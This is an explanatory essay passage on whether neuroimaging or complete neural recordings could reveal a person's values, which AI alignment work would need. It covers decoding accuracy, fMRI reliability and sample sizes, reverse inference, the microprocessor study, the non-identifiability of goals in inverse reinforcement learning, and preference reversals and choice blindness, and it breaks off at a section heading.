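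Smith, Bernheim and colleagues (2013), in *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices*, wanted to predict what people would choose when economists can't observe their choices. Cleaner air isn't sold, for example, so there are no sales figures to show how much people value it. They used activity from the whole brain to fit models that predicted real choices, then tested the models on items and groups of people not used to fit them. Predicting for new people is harder because their brains differ in shape and in how strongly they respond. Smith and colleagues make the fairly modest claim that the predictions were accurate enough to show that the approach is feasible.

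*Appearance Matters* (Van der Laan, De Ridder and colleagues, 2012) tested whether brain activity could predict which of two food packages people would choose. In the best of several brain regions, activity patterns predicted the choice 61.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On average, the striatum responded more to the packages people preferred, but the regions that predicted choices best were a visual area and an area at the front of the brain that earlier studies had linked to healthy food choices. If most people preferred the same designs, a decoder in the visual area could have detected what a package looked like rather than how much someone wanted it.

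A simple calculation shows why a real value signal can produce such low accuracy. Suppose Ruth's average responses to the soup and the sandwich differ by $D$, and the noise in each response has a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The chance that the preferred dish produces the stronger response on a given occasion is

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{D}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right) ,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An accuracy of 61% corresponds to a difference of about $0.4\sigma$. If Ruth looked at each dish four times and the researcher averaged the responses, the noise would halve and accuracy would rise to 72%. After 16 viewings it would reach 87%. In practice the gains would probably be smaller, because she would get bored and her response to the sixteenth picture of soup might have little to do with lunch.

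Accuracy also depends on which choices the researchers test. With $D = 2\sigma$, a single viewing would give the right answer 92% of the time. So scans should do best when Ruth strongly prefers one dish, but then she could also tell the researcher without hesitation. Someone who knew her habits might do well too. If she orders soup on four days out of five, someone who always predicts "soup" will be right 80% of the time.

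### Whether scans add anything to ratings

Brain data would be more useful if they improved predictions that researchers could already make from a person's ratings. *Implicit IAT Measures and Neurophysiological fNIRS Markers in Response to High-Engagement Advertising* cites an influential experiment by Brian Knutson and colleagues as evidence that brain activity can predict purchases more accurately than ratings alone. In that 2007 experiment, 26 people in a scanner saw a product, then its price, and then decided whether to buy it, and some of the purchases were real. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, was higher for products that people then bought. Activity in the insula, which earlier work had linked to anticipating losses, was higher when the price seemed excessive.

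The brain data alone predicted about 60% of the purchasing decisions, compared with 50% by chance. People also rated how much they wanted each product and how much they would pay for it, and these ratings predicted purchases much better than the scans did. Combining the ratings with the brain data predicted purchases slightly better than the ratings alone.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the scans, however. Participants gave their ratings after the shopping task, so they may have rated a product highly because they remembered buying it. A better test would collect ratings before the choices and fit two models, one using ratings $q$ alone and the other using ratings and brain responses $r$:

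$$\log\frac{P(\text{buy})}{1-P(\text{buy})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 q + \beta_2 r .$$

The researchers would then compare how well the two models predict new choices. If the model using only ratings correctly predicted 80 of 100 purchases and the model combining ratings with brain data predicted 81, the improvement might be real but would hardly justify scanning people's brains.

Scans might help more when people misreport what they want. Ruth might be embarrassed to tell a vegetarian friend how much she likes chicken, for example. Unlike her private thoughts, this preference can be checked against what she later orders when her friend isn't there. Smith and colleagues had a similar use in mind, but they showed that brain data can stand in for missing choices. That is easier than correcting a dishonest answer, since someone hiding her preference might also look away from the picture or think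 about something else.

### Forecasting what crowds will do

Some surprising results come from using brain scans of a small group to predict the behaviour of a much larger one. Berns and Moore (2012) scanned 27 teenagers while they listened to clips of 120 songs by little-known artists. The researchers had collected the scans for a different study and only later decided to compare them with three years of sales. Activity in the teenagers' ventral striatum weakly predicted which songs sold well, but their ratings of the songs did not.

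Falk, Berkman and Lieberman (2012) showed about 30 smokers advertisements from three television campaigns for a telephone helpline. Ranking the campaigns by activity in the smokers' medial prefrontal cortex gave the same order as ranking them by the increase in calls to the helpline, while the smokers' own ratings gave a different order. Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017) asked 30 people whether they would give money to each of 36 film projects from a crowdfunding website. Activity in the nucleus accumbens forecast which projects would reach their funding goals, but the participants' own decisions did not.

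These studies are small. The strength of evidence for a market forecast depends on the number of songs or campaigns tested as well as the number of people scanned. Three campaigns can be ranked in only six ways, so a random ranking would be right one time in six. Researchers can also try several brain regions and measures of success, which gives them more chances to find a match by luck.

Genevsky and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for why scans might forecast a market better than the scanned people's choices do. They found that activity in the medial prefrontal cortex predicted each participant's own choices but not the success of the projects. They think that early emotional responses are fairly similar across people, whereas final choices also depend on tastes and circumstances that vary from person to person. A group's average emotional response could then predict strangers'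 choices better than the group's own decisions do.

If this explanation is right, these forecasts are of little help in learning about one person, because averaging removes whatever makes Ruth's response different from everyone else's. A film company might not need those differences, but an AI developer who wants to know what Ruth cares about would.

### A reliable response that can't rank people

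To predict what Ruth will choose for her next lunch, researchers compare her brain responses to different dishes, but to predict a lasting trait, they usually have to compare her with other people. A brain response can be good for predicting her lunch and nearly useless for predicting the trait.

Suppose almost everyone's striatum responds more to food they like than to food they dislike, and the average difference is 10 units. People truly differ from this average with a standard deviation of 1 unit, and the error in measuring any one person has a standard deviation of 2. In a group of 25, the standard error of the average is

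$$\frac{\sqrt{1^2 + 2^2}}{\sqrt{25}} \approx 0.45 ,$$

so the effect of 10 units is unmistakable. But if researchers want to know who has an unusually large response, most of the variation they see is error. The usual measure of this is reliability, the share of the variation between people that reflects real differences:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{1^2}{1^2 + 2^2} = 0.2 .$$

If the researchers scanned the same people again, the two sets of results would correlate at only about 0.2. The effect varies little from person to person, which helps make it easy to detect but also makes it hard to rank people by it.

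Low reliability is common. In 2020, Maxwell Elliott and colleagues combined 90 experiments that had measured people's fMRI responses to a task more than once, and found an average reliability of about 0.4. Those experiments covered standard measures from particular brain regions, and combining many measurements can give a more reliable result.

Unreliable measurements weaken any correlation between brain and trait. If the true correlation is $r_{\text{true}}$, researchers will on average observe

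$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{R_{\text{brain}} \times R_{\text{trait}}} ,$$

where the two $R$s are the reliabilities of the brain measure and of the test or questionnaire. Suppose the true correlation is 0.5, the brain measure has a reliability of 0.4 and the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8. The observed correlation will be about 0.28. Even if the brain measure and the trait were perfectly correlated, the observed figure would only be 0.57.

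*How measurement noise limits the accuracy of brain-behaviour predictions* (2024) reports the reliability of the tests and questionnaires whose results researchers try to predict. Some tests of cognitive ability have reliabilities above 0.9, but many other measures are between 0.31 and 0.82. The table shows the effect of these differences when the true correlation is 0.5 and the brain measure's reliability is 0.4. The last column gives the number of people needed for an 80% chance of detecting the correlation at the usual 5% significance level.

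| Reliability of the trait measure | Observed correlation | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 85 |
| 0.60 | 0.24 | 129 |
| 0.31 | 0.18 | 251 |

A more reliable questionnaire can therefore reduce the number of people a study needs to scan. According to the 2024 paper, studies with very reliable measures can use hundreds of people instead of thousands if the true association is strong enough.

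### Why small studies of traits mislead

Real correlations between brain features and traits are usually much weaker than those in that table. Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, correlated brain features with cognitive abilities and mental health in three of the largest collections of brain scans, with about 50,000 people in total. Half of the correlations between a single brain feature and a trait were weaker than 0.01, and only the top 1% exceeded 0.06. When the researchers repeated the analysis with samples of different sizes, larger samples gave more consistent results, but replication rates only began to improve when the samples reached the thousands.

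The median neuroimaging study had about 25 participants. With so few, a correlation has to be at least 0.40 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation is 0.1, a study of this size will usually miss it, and any significant result in the right direction will exaggerate it at least fourfold. Journals have tended to publish the significant results, so they published many large correlations between brain measures and traits that later studies couldn't reproduce.

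Marek and colleagues found that brain measures were more strongly linked to cognitive tests than to mental health questionnaires. *Replicability and generalizability in population psychiatric neuroimaging* puts the correlation between brain measures and mental health symptoms at about 0.10 at most. Values are probably also hard to measure from brain data, since they seem more like questionnaire answers than memory test scores.

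### Whether smaller samples can work

Marek and colleagues' figures for single brain features are low partly because any one feature contains little information. A multivariate model, like a decoder, combines thousands of features. In *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes* (BWAS stands for "brain-wide association study"), a 2023 reply, Spisak and colleagues found that multivariate models using the correlations in activity between brain regions predicted traits with an average correlation of 0.2. They calculated that a result that explains 1% of the variation between people has an 80% chance of replicating with 801 participants, and that one that explains 2% has the same chance with 399.

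This is a fair correction to the idea that every such study needs thousands of people. But a result can replicate perfectly and still be too weak to say much about an individual. *Reliability and predictability of phenotype information from functional connectivity in large imaging datasets* reports that most studies find correlations of 0.1 to 0.4 between people's traits and the predictions from their scans. If both follow a normal distribution, the chance of correctly saying which of two random people scores higher is

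$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi} .$$

| Correlation | Variation explained | Chance of ordering two people correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 53% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 56% |
| 0.4 | 16% | 63% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 80% |

If a model's predictions of anxiety had a correlation of 0.1 with people's measured anxiety, a researcher using it would correctly identify the more anxious of two people only slightly more often than by tossing a coin.

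Studies can also get by with fewer people by choosing participants who differ more from each other, as *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies* (Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues, 2024) recommends. If the correlation in the whole population is 0.1, a study that scans only the top and bottom quarters on the trait needs about 420 people instead of 780. This makes a link easier to find, but it doesn't strengthen the link for the half of people in the middle.

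Longer scans also improve predictions. *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies* (2025) found that for scans of up to about 20 minutes, accuracy depends on the total scanning time, which is the number of people multiplied by the minutes each is scanned. Scanning 1,000 people for 20 minutes is therefore about as good as scanning 2,000 people for ten. Beyond 20 minutes, adding people helps more than adding minutes, but each extra person also has to be recruited and tested. If that costs $500 per person and scanning costs $10 a minute (invented figures), the 20-minute study costs $700,000 and the ten-minute study $1.2 million. With realistic costs, 30-minute scans were the best value on average, and saved 22% compared with ten-minute scans.

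*On the replicability of diffusion weighted MRI-based brain-behavior models* (2025) reports results from scans that trace the brain's wiring by measuring how water moves along nerve fibres. With no more than 425 people in the initial sample, 21 of 58 links between wiring and behaviour replicated. Half of the links with stable traits replicated, compared with 19% of those with passing states. This is mildly encouraging for a project about values, which are also stable. But the links that needed more than 400 people explained less than 2% of the variation, and the paper argues that models needing such large samples will have little practical use.

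A result may also hold in one population and fail in another. Wang, McPherson and colleagues (2026) report in *Replicability of multivariate brain-behaviour associations depends on clinical profile* that whether a link between brain data and behaviour replicates can depend on which psychiatric conditions the participants have.

### Scans against questionnaires

In *Guardian Angels*, the writer Gwern (2026) suggests that resting fMRI scans might eventually reveal the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). But he estimates that matching a pen-and-paper questionnaire may take hundreds of thousands or millions of scans. Neither of the two studies he cites for this estimate includes that figure.

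The first appears to be an early version of *Different scaling of linear models and deep learning in UKBiobank brain images* (Schulz, Yeo and colleagues, 2020), which used scans of 9,300 people from UK Biobank, a large British health study. It predicted age, sex, fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems), household income and household size, but didn't try to predict personality. Accuracy was still rising at about 8,000 people, and each doubling of the sample brought a similar gain. It is reasonable to expect larger samples to improve accuracy further, but these results don't show how large a sample would be needed to match a questionnaire.

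Schulz and colleagues also tested whether better software could make up for a lack of data. Deep neural networks were much more accurate than simple linear models at recognising handwritten digits, but not at predicting traits from brain scans. On structural scans, an award-winning network and a linear model both explained 61% of the variation in age. To test whether noise could be the reason, they added heavy noise to the pictures of digits and compared linear models with kernel models, an older method that can also find complicated patterns. The kernel models lost their usual advantage, and accuracy kept rising with more data, as it did for the scans. Brain scans may therefore be too noisy for software to find the complicated patterns in them yet.

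The second study is probably Liu, Abdellaoui and colleagues (2023), who looked for links between brain scans and six variables, including neuroticism, in 37,447 people. About 300 people were enough to find highly replicable links with age, but the other variables needed between 1,500 and 3,900. Those numbers are far below Gwern's because Liu and colleagues asked an easier question, which was how many people it takes to show that a link exists. A link can be real but much too weak to replace a questionnaire.

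*Performance reserves in brain-imaging-based phenotype prediction* (Schulz, Bzdok and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence. It estimates that increasing the sample from 1,000 people to a million would make predictions of cognitive and mental health traits three to nine times better, but that accuracy would remain "worryingly low". If a model trained on 1,000 people explains 1% of the variation in a trait, and "three to nine times better" refers to that percentage, a million scans would raise it to between 3% and 9%, a correlation of 0.17 to 0.30. Scores from two sittings of a good personality questionnaire typically correlate at around 0.8. So Gwern is right that enormous numbers of scans would be needed, but the evidence suggests that even a million might not be enough.

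This estimate assumes scans and methods like today's. According to Schulz, Bzdok and colleagues, combining several kinds of scan often improves accuracy as much as doubling the sample. However, *Individual characteristics outperform resting-state fMRI for the prediction of behavioral phenotypes* (2024) found that accuracy levelled off after about 2,000 people. Its brain measures and predicted outcomes differed from those in the 2020 study, which may explain the disagreement. As a check, it also tested predictions of whether people had eaten fish the day before, and accuracy stayed at chance at every sample size.

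In the 2024 paper, characteristics such as age and sex predicted behaviour better than resting fMRI did, although adding the scans sometimes helped. A scan can reveal a person's age and sex quite well, so a model that seems to predict a psychological trait from a scan may partly be detecting those. To show that the scan adds information beyond these characteristics, researchers have to compare the model with one given the person's age and sex.

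Brain data have predicted personality itself only weakly. In a study of 884 young adults, an hour of resting fMRI per person reliably predicted only one of the Big Five traits, openness, with a correlation of 0.24. Dadi and colleagues found in 2021 that brain scans explained up to 52% of the variation in age but less than 4% of the variation in neuroticism. Errors in the neuroticism questionnaire explain some of this gap, since ages are known exactly, but not most of it. If the questionnaire's reliability is 0.8, correcting for its errors raises 4% only to 5%.

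Behavioural records predict personality much better than brain data do. In 2015, Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell predicted people's personality scores from the pages they had liked on Facebook. The average correlation was 0.56, compared with 0.49 for a friend's answers to a short questionnaire about them. Likes also cost almost nothing to collect and don't require a brain scan.

Studies that compare scans with questionnaires can't show that a scan is the more accurate of the two, because they treat the questionnaire answers as correct. If a scan measured something real about a person that she got wrong on the form, the comparison would count this as an error. That possibility doesn't justify reading the results more generously, but researchers could test it by using both the scan and the questionnaire to predict something else, such as whether she donates to an animal charity over the next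 year, and seeing which does better.

### Political and moral outlook

As with other traits, early findings linking brain structure to politics held up poorly in a larger study. In 2011, Ryota Kanai and colleagues scanned 90 students in London. Those who called themselves conservative tended to have a larger right amygdala, a region involved in fear and other emotions. Self-described liberals tended to have more grey matter in the anterior cingulate cortex, which helps detect conflicts and errors. In 2024, Petropoulos Petalas, Schumacher and Scholte repeated the analysis with 928 people in the Netherlands. They found a much weaker link with the amygdala and none with the anterior cingulate cortex.

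Other studies have used brain activity instead of anatomy. In a 2014 experiment by Woo-Young Ahn and colleagues, 83 people looked at disgusting and other emotional pictures, none of them political. The researchers reported that they could accurately predict someone's political views from the brain's response to a single disgusting picture. In 2022, Yang, Wilson and colleagues predicted whether people were liberal or conservative from scans made during nine different tasks, using 174 adults with an average age of 21, all from a project at one American university. Both studies reported high accuracy, but in similar studies of other traits, impressive results from samples of this size have weakened in larger ones. These methods would have to work on older people, in other countries and without refitting before anyone relied on them.

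Even an accurate prediction of whether someone is liberal or conservative wouldn't reveal much about their values. The labels mean different things in Ohio and the Netherlands, and people who share a label disagree about a great deal. Ruth's concern for animals, for example, might not affect her label at all. Predicting the label is also of limited use because most people will state theirs if asked.

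Research on moral judgement comes closer to values, but it usually doesn't try to decode them. In 2023, Frederic Hopp and colleagues scanned 64 people while they judged short descriptions of wrongdoing, such as harming someone, cheating or betraying a group. Different kinds of wrongdoing produced distinguishable patterns of brain activity, and people's responses also varied with their political views. A decoder based on these patterns could detect that someone was reading about cruelty rather than cheating. To measure how much that person cares about cruelty, it would also have to distinguish their response from that of someone who understood the story equally well but cared less.

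When researchers trained models to classify people's cognitive test scores from their brain activity, the models consistently misclassified people who didn't fit the typical profile of a high or low scorer. This suggests that the models had partly learned the profile instead of the ability. A model trained to predict concern for animals could fail in the same way. If most of the concerned people in its training data were young vegetarians in cities, it might do well on people like them and badly on a sheep farmer who sits up all night with a sick lamb.

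## Whether a complete recording would settle what a person values

With more and better data, a model might learn to distinguish concern for animals from being a young vegetarian. Suppose engineers recorded every spike in Ruth's brain for a year, along with everything she saw, said and did. Researchers have given several reasons to doubt that anyone could work out her values even from this recording. Some are mainly criticisms of current methods, but others would apply to any recording.

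### From an active region to a mental process

In a typical brain-imaging study, researchers have people do something that involves a particular mental process, such as winning money, and see which brain regions become active. Anyone reading Ruth's recording has to reason in the other direction, from the activity to the process. Neuroscientists call this *reverse inference*. If the striatum is active when people get a reward, and Ruth's striatum is active now, it doesn't follow that she is getting a reward, because other things may activate the striatum too.

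In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, Poldrack (2006) gives examples of researchers inferring mental states from brain activity. One group concluded that people find it rewarding to punish cheats, because punishing them activated the striatum. Another scanned mother rats and concluded that suckling pups was more rewarding to them than cocaine.

Such an inference can still provide some evidence, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. Suppose a region is active in 80% of tasks that involve reward and 40% of tasks that don't. If a researcher starts out thinking that reward is as likely as not, then after seeing the activity she should believe

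$$P(\text{reward} \mid \text{active}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.5} \approx 0.67 .$$

If she had started at 10%, the same activity would only have raised her estimate to 18%.

Poldrack did this calculation with real data on Broca's area, whose role in language is one of the best-known links between a brain region and a mental function. In a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons, a 20 mm cube in this area was active in 166 of the 869 that involved language (19%) and 199 of the 2,353 that didn't (8%). Activity there is therefore weak evidence that a task involves language. It multiplies the odds by about 2.3, which raises an even chance to 69%.

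People outside neuroscience make the same mistake. A 2011 New York Times article inferred from activity in the insula that people literally love their iPhones. Poldrack and 44 other neuroscientists replied that such activity could reflect any of several processes, and that studies of decision-making link it more often to negative emotions than to positive ones.

A good reply to the simple version of the argument is that a complete recording would contain far more than one active region. If ten independent pieces of evidence each doubled the odds that reward was involved, together they would multiply those odds by 1,024. Finer detail also seems to help. In Poldrack's data, activity in a 4 mm cube multiplied the odds that language was involved by 4.5, compared with 1.7 for a 40 mm cube. Modern decoders already rely on patterns across many voxels or neurons.

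A pattern of brain activity can be specific to an experiment as well as to a mental process. *Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition* reports little evidence that the most precise decoders work at other research sites, with other experimental designs or on other groups of people. *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* describes training decoders on many studies at once, which makes it harder for them to learn features specific to a single task.

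Pooling studies requires common labels, and these can be crude. *Systems-level decoding reveals the cognitive and behavioral profile of the human intraparietal sulcus* used a database of roughly 3,000 terms extracted automatically from published abstracts, including "working memory" but also "greater extent". The study also set the starting probability of every term to 50%, which makes terms easier to compare but doesn't give the probability that a particular person is in the state a term describes. Decoding a person's values would require labelled examples of people who hold each value, which better electrodes wouldn't provide.

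### Recording everything in a microchip

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether complete data would lead to understanding. They applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early computers and game consoles. Engineers already know how this chip works, so Jonas and Kording could check their results against the right answer. They could also record all 3,510 of its transistors without error, at about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. They treated starting up each of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as a "behaviour" of the chip.

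| Analysis | What it found | What it missed or got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their wiring (from an earlier study) | Several "types", including one that controls access to the chip's short-term stores | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Removing one transistor at a time | 1,565 made no difference, 1,560 stopped all three games, and 385 stopped one or two | No transistor is specialised for a game; each helps with simple operations such as addition |
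| Comparing each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors with a strong relationship | The examples they checked had no direct role in setting the brightness |
| Averaging activity over areas of the chip | Rhythms that looked like brain waves | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
| Predicting one area's activity from another's past activity | Some real influences between areas | Other real influences |
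| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | Matches to the chip's clock and to the signal for reading or writing memory | How the chip processes information |

The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski calls the comparison between brains and chips "provocative, but misleading" in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. Brains have a lot of redundancy, so one circuit can often compensate for another, and they rewire themselves as they learn. A chip does neither, and its software is separate from its hardware. Sejnowski doesn't think methods for understanding brains should necessarily work on chips. Another neuroscientist, Anthony Zador, largely agrees with Jonas and Kording that it isn't clear whether current methods could ever explain how the brain computes.

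Jonas and Kording accept that generalising from chips to brains requires care, but point out that the chip should in many ways have been easier to understand. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, thinks artificial neural networks are a better test because they are more like brains and researchers can still observe and change every part of them.

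Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, removed parts of a small network one at a time and measured how well it then played Space Invaders. When they removed one neuron with all 11 of its connections, the network played about as well as before. When they cut only that neuron's connection to itself, the score fell more than after any other single cut. The two results gave contradictory evidence about whether the neuron mattered.

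They got a more coherent answer by removing many combinations of parts and averaging the effect of each part across them. Suppose either of two neurons can do a job alone. Removing just one has no effect, so neither seems to matter when each is tested singly. If the network scores 100 points with at least one of them and zero with neither, averaging over both orders of removal gives each neuron 50 points. In their network, the neuron that had seemed unimportant was the most important by this measure. So the methods Jonas and Kording used probably caused part of the failure on the chip, and better methods might fix that part. But $N$ parts have $2^N$ combinations, so nobody could try them all in a brain.

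Researchers can also read something out of a system without understanding it. A speech implant works although nobody can fully explain how the brain produces speech. Jonas and Kording had some success of this kind when they found the clock, but they relied on comparing their six patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew. Researchers have no such list for Ruth's values.

### Many goals that fit the same behaviour

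Someone who could predict everything a person did might still not know what that person wanted. Researchers use inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, to try to infer goals from behaviour. They describe goals as a reward function, which gives each action in each situation a number for how desirable it is.

Some of the uncertainty about a reward function is fairly easy to resolve. Suppose the café gives Ruth a stamp for each soup, and ten stamps earn a free pie. She might order soup because she likes it or because she wants the pie. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that one can always fit her behaviour perfectly by setting the reward for each action to

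$$\hat{r}(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) ,$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is how often she takes action $a$ in situation $s$. This estimate credits the soup itself with the value of the future pie, so it will give bad predictions once the café stops issuing stamps. An experiment that removes the stamps could separate the two explanations.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a problem that experiments can't necessarily fix. People make mistakes, so an observer has to infer both a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, the process that turns a person's goals into actions. Any pair that gives the right behaviour $\pi$ fits the data:

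$$p(R) = \pi .$$

Suppose Ruth always orders soup, except when she's tired, when she orders chicken. At least four accounts fit.

| Account | What Ruth wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Soup normally, chicken when tired | Takes what she wants most |
| Weak-willed | Soup every day | Takes what she wants most, except when tired |
| Perverse | Chicken normally, soup when tired | Takes what she wants least |
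| Empty | Nothing | Follows a fixed rule |

An assistant trying to help her would order chicken on a tired Friday if it believed the rational account, and soup if it believed the weak-willed one. If it believed the perverse account, it would always give her the opposite of what she ordered. Watching more lunches wouldn't show which account is right, because all four predict the same orders.

The perverse account works for any behaviour. Let $-R$ be the reverse of Ruth's goals, and let $-p$ be a planner that reverses whatever goals it receives before acting on them. The two reversals cancel out:

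$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi .$$

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest account doesn't help settle what Ruth values. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an account. The perverse account is only slightly longer than the rational one, because it adds two minus signs. The empty account may be the shortest of all, since it only has to list what she does. A realistic account also has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is.

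This last step is less certain than the others. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture and support it with mostly qualitative arguments. Their result also depends on using a reasonable programming language, because one could invent a language in which the true account was extremely short. The shortest program that predicts Ruth's behaviour might include her goals, since "she cares about animals" summarises what she would do in a thousand different shops. But that program needn't separate her goals from her mistakes in the way that she would.

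People often agree about what others want, so they must have some way around the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann think we all rely on assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake (*normative assumptions*), and that we can't get these from observation alone. One example is the assumption that someone who pulls their hand out of a fire didn't want to be burned.

An observer who is wrong about how a person plans can infer the wrong goals. Suppose Ruth values an immediate chicken sandwich at 5 and the satisfaction of having eaten soup at 8, but that satisfaction comes two days after the meal. If she discounts a reward that is $t$ days away by dividing it by $1+t$, then five days before the meal she prefers the soup, by $8/8 = 1$ to $5/6 \approx 0.83$. At the counter she prefers the chicken, by 5 to $8/3 \approx 2.67$. Her goals haven't changed, but an observer who assumed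 that she discounts by the same percentage each day would conclude that they had. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) notes that Ruth's kind of discounting is thought to fit people better than a constant daily percentage, and that a person's goals can remain ambiguous even with infinite data on behaviour.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning from tasks where researchers already know the reward. For instance, they could watch people play a game with a known score and learn how goals and behaviour relate. This is sensible, but it assumes people make similar mistakes when pursuing a score and when acting on their values.

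### Whether looking inside breaks the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is about behaviour, and a recording of every spike would contain much more than that. It could rule out some accounts that fit the behaviour equally well. For example, if Ruth's brain compares the two dishes before she orders, the empty account, in which she only follows a fixed rule, is wrong. The recording might also show that the comparison works differently when she is tired.

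Even with a complete recording, it is hard to rule out the perverse explanation that a person chooses what she dislikes most. Suppose researchers find a signal in her brain that is 5 for soup and 2 for chicken, and a circuit that picks the dish with the larger number. They could call the signal "wanting" and say that she picks the dish she wants most, or call it "aversion" and say that she picks the dish she dislikes most. The neural activity would be the same either way.

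Few people would accept the second description. The signal might also rise when Ruth smiles, or make her more likely to repeat an action, and we usually associate both with wanting. That seems a good reason to call the signal wanting, but doing so relies on a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Complete internal data would make such assumptions easier to apply, but we would still need them.

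The choice is much less obvious when several signals could count as wanting. Kent Berridge and colleagues found that rats with almost no dopamine stopped seeking food but still reacted to sweet tastes with the usual signs of pleasure, so an animal can like something without pursuing it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1971) described an addict who craves a drug and also wants not to crave it. A recording of him might contain strong signals for both desires. To say that he values sobriety, we have to decide that his objection to the craving has more authority than the craving itself. We can't decide this by comparing the strength of the signals. Ruth's hunger at the lunch counter, for example, might easily produce more activity than her concern for animals.

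In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) raise a related objection to treating values as a ranking of options. They argue that preferences leave out the "thick" content of values. Calling a farm "cruel", for example, both describes and condemns it, while a preference for soup over chicken does neither. They also argue that some values may have no common scale. Ruth might think that neither visiting her father nor volunteering at an animal shelter is better, and still think so if someone offers her £5 to volunteer. If she valued the two exactly equally, the £5 should make volunteering better. A decoder that gave each option a single number would therefore misrepresent her values.

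### Preferences that depend on the question

A person may also have no settled preference to record. Some psychologists think that people often construct their preferences while answering a question, and that the way researchers ask it affects the answer.

The best-known evidence comes from bets. One pair that economists later used looked like this:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Prize | Loss otherwise | Average result |
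|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 35 in 36 | $4 | $1 | $3.86 |
| Riskier | 11 in 36 | $16 | $1.50 | $3.85 |

In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked 173 students to choose between a safer bet and a riskier one with a larger prize, for several such pairs, and to say how much money they would accept for each bet. Of these students, 73% put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they chose the safer one. If the students were merely careless, they should also have often chosen the riskier bet and put a higher price on the safer one, but 83% never did. One explanation is that people focus more on the size of the prize when they have to name a price. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to make the effect disappear, partly by using real money, and failed.

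A perfect recording could show a value signal that was stronger for the safer of two bets when a student chose between them, but stronger for the riskier one when she priced them. Both readings would be accurate, and researchers would still have to decide whether her choice or her prices revealed what she really preferred.

Choice blindness experiments show that people can also lose track of what they chose. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, they used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than 26% of the swaps. Many who missed a swap explained their choice by mentioning features that only the rejected face had.

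The same group got similar results with moral opinions, which may matter more to people than a preference between two strangers' faces. In 2012, they asked 160 people to rate their agreement with moral statements, then secretly reversed the meaning of two statements after people had answered. When participants discussed their answers, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of their original view on at least one.

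These results are embarrassing for anyone who treats a single answer as a person's value, but they don't show that people have no lasting values. Unreliable questions can make stable attitudes look unstable. In 2008, Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder found that Americans' answers to individual policy questions changed a lot between surveys, but that averages over many related questions were much more stable. If answers to related questions correlate at 0.4, the average of ten of them has a reliability of

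$$\frac{10 \times 0.4}{1 + 9 \times 0.4} \approx 0.87 .$$

Broad values also seem fairly stable over several years when researchers measure them with questionnaires, though people may have a stable but mistaken picture of themselves. Still, Ruth most plausibly has a lasting concern for animals but no exact, fixed price at which she would give up a chicken sandwich. A decoder that gave such a price to the penny would be more precise than her actual preference.

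### Values that are not in use

A year of recordings would cover only the situations Ruth encountered that year. If nobody offered her a bribe, the recordings might contain no activity that would reveal whether she would take one. Jonas and Kording's study of a chip had the same limit. They recorded the chip only while it started up three games, so many of its functions probably didn't appear in the data.

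The number of possible situations doubles with each yes-or-no detail that could affect a person's decision, such as whether a friend is watching. Twenty such details give $2^{20}$ combinations, or just over a million. Someone who made ten moral decisions a day for 80 years would make about 292,000, so even a lifetime's recording would leave most combinations untested.

This calculation treats each combination as unrelated to the others, which exaggerates the problem. If Ruth cares about animal suffering in general, her reactions to hens and pigs are good evidence of how she would react to ducks. Researchers could also ask her to imagine situations she hasn't met, but imagined choices can differ from real ones. In 2012, Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues had people choose between keeping money and sparing someone else electric shocks. People were more selfish when they believed the money and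 shocks were real than when the choice was hypothetical.

The strongest reply is that values, like long-term memories, are probably stored in the brain's structure, so a map of that structure or a working emulation of the brain might reveal values that a recording of every neural spike would miss.

### What to check the decoder against

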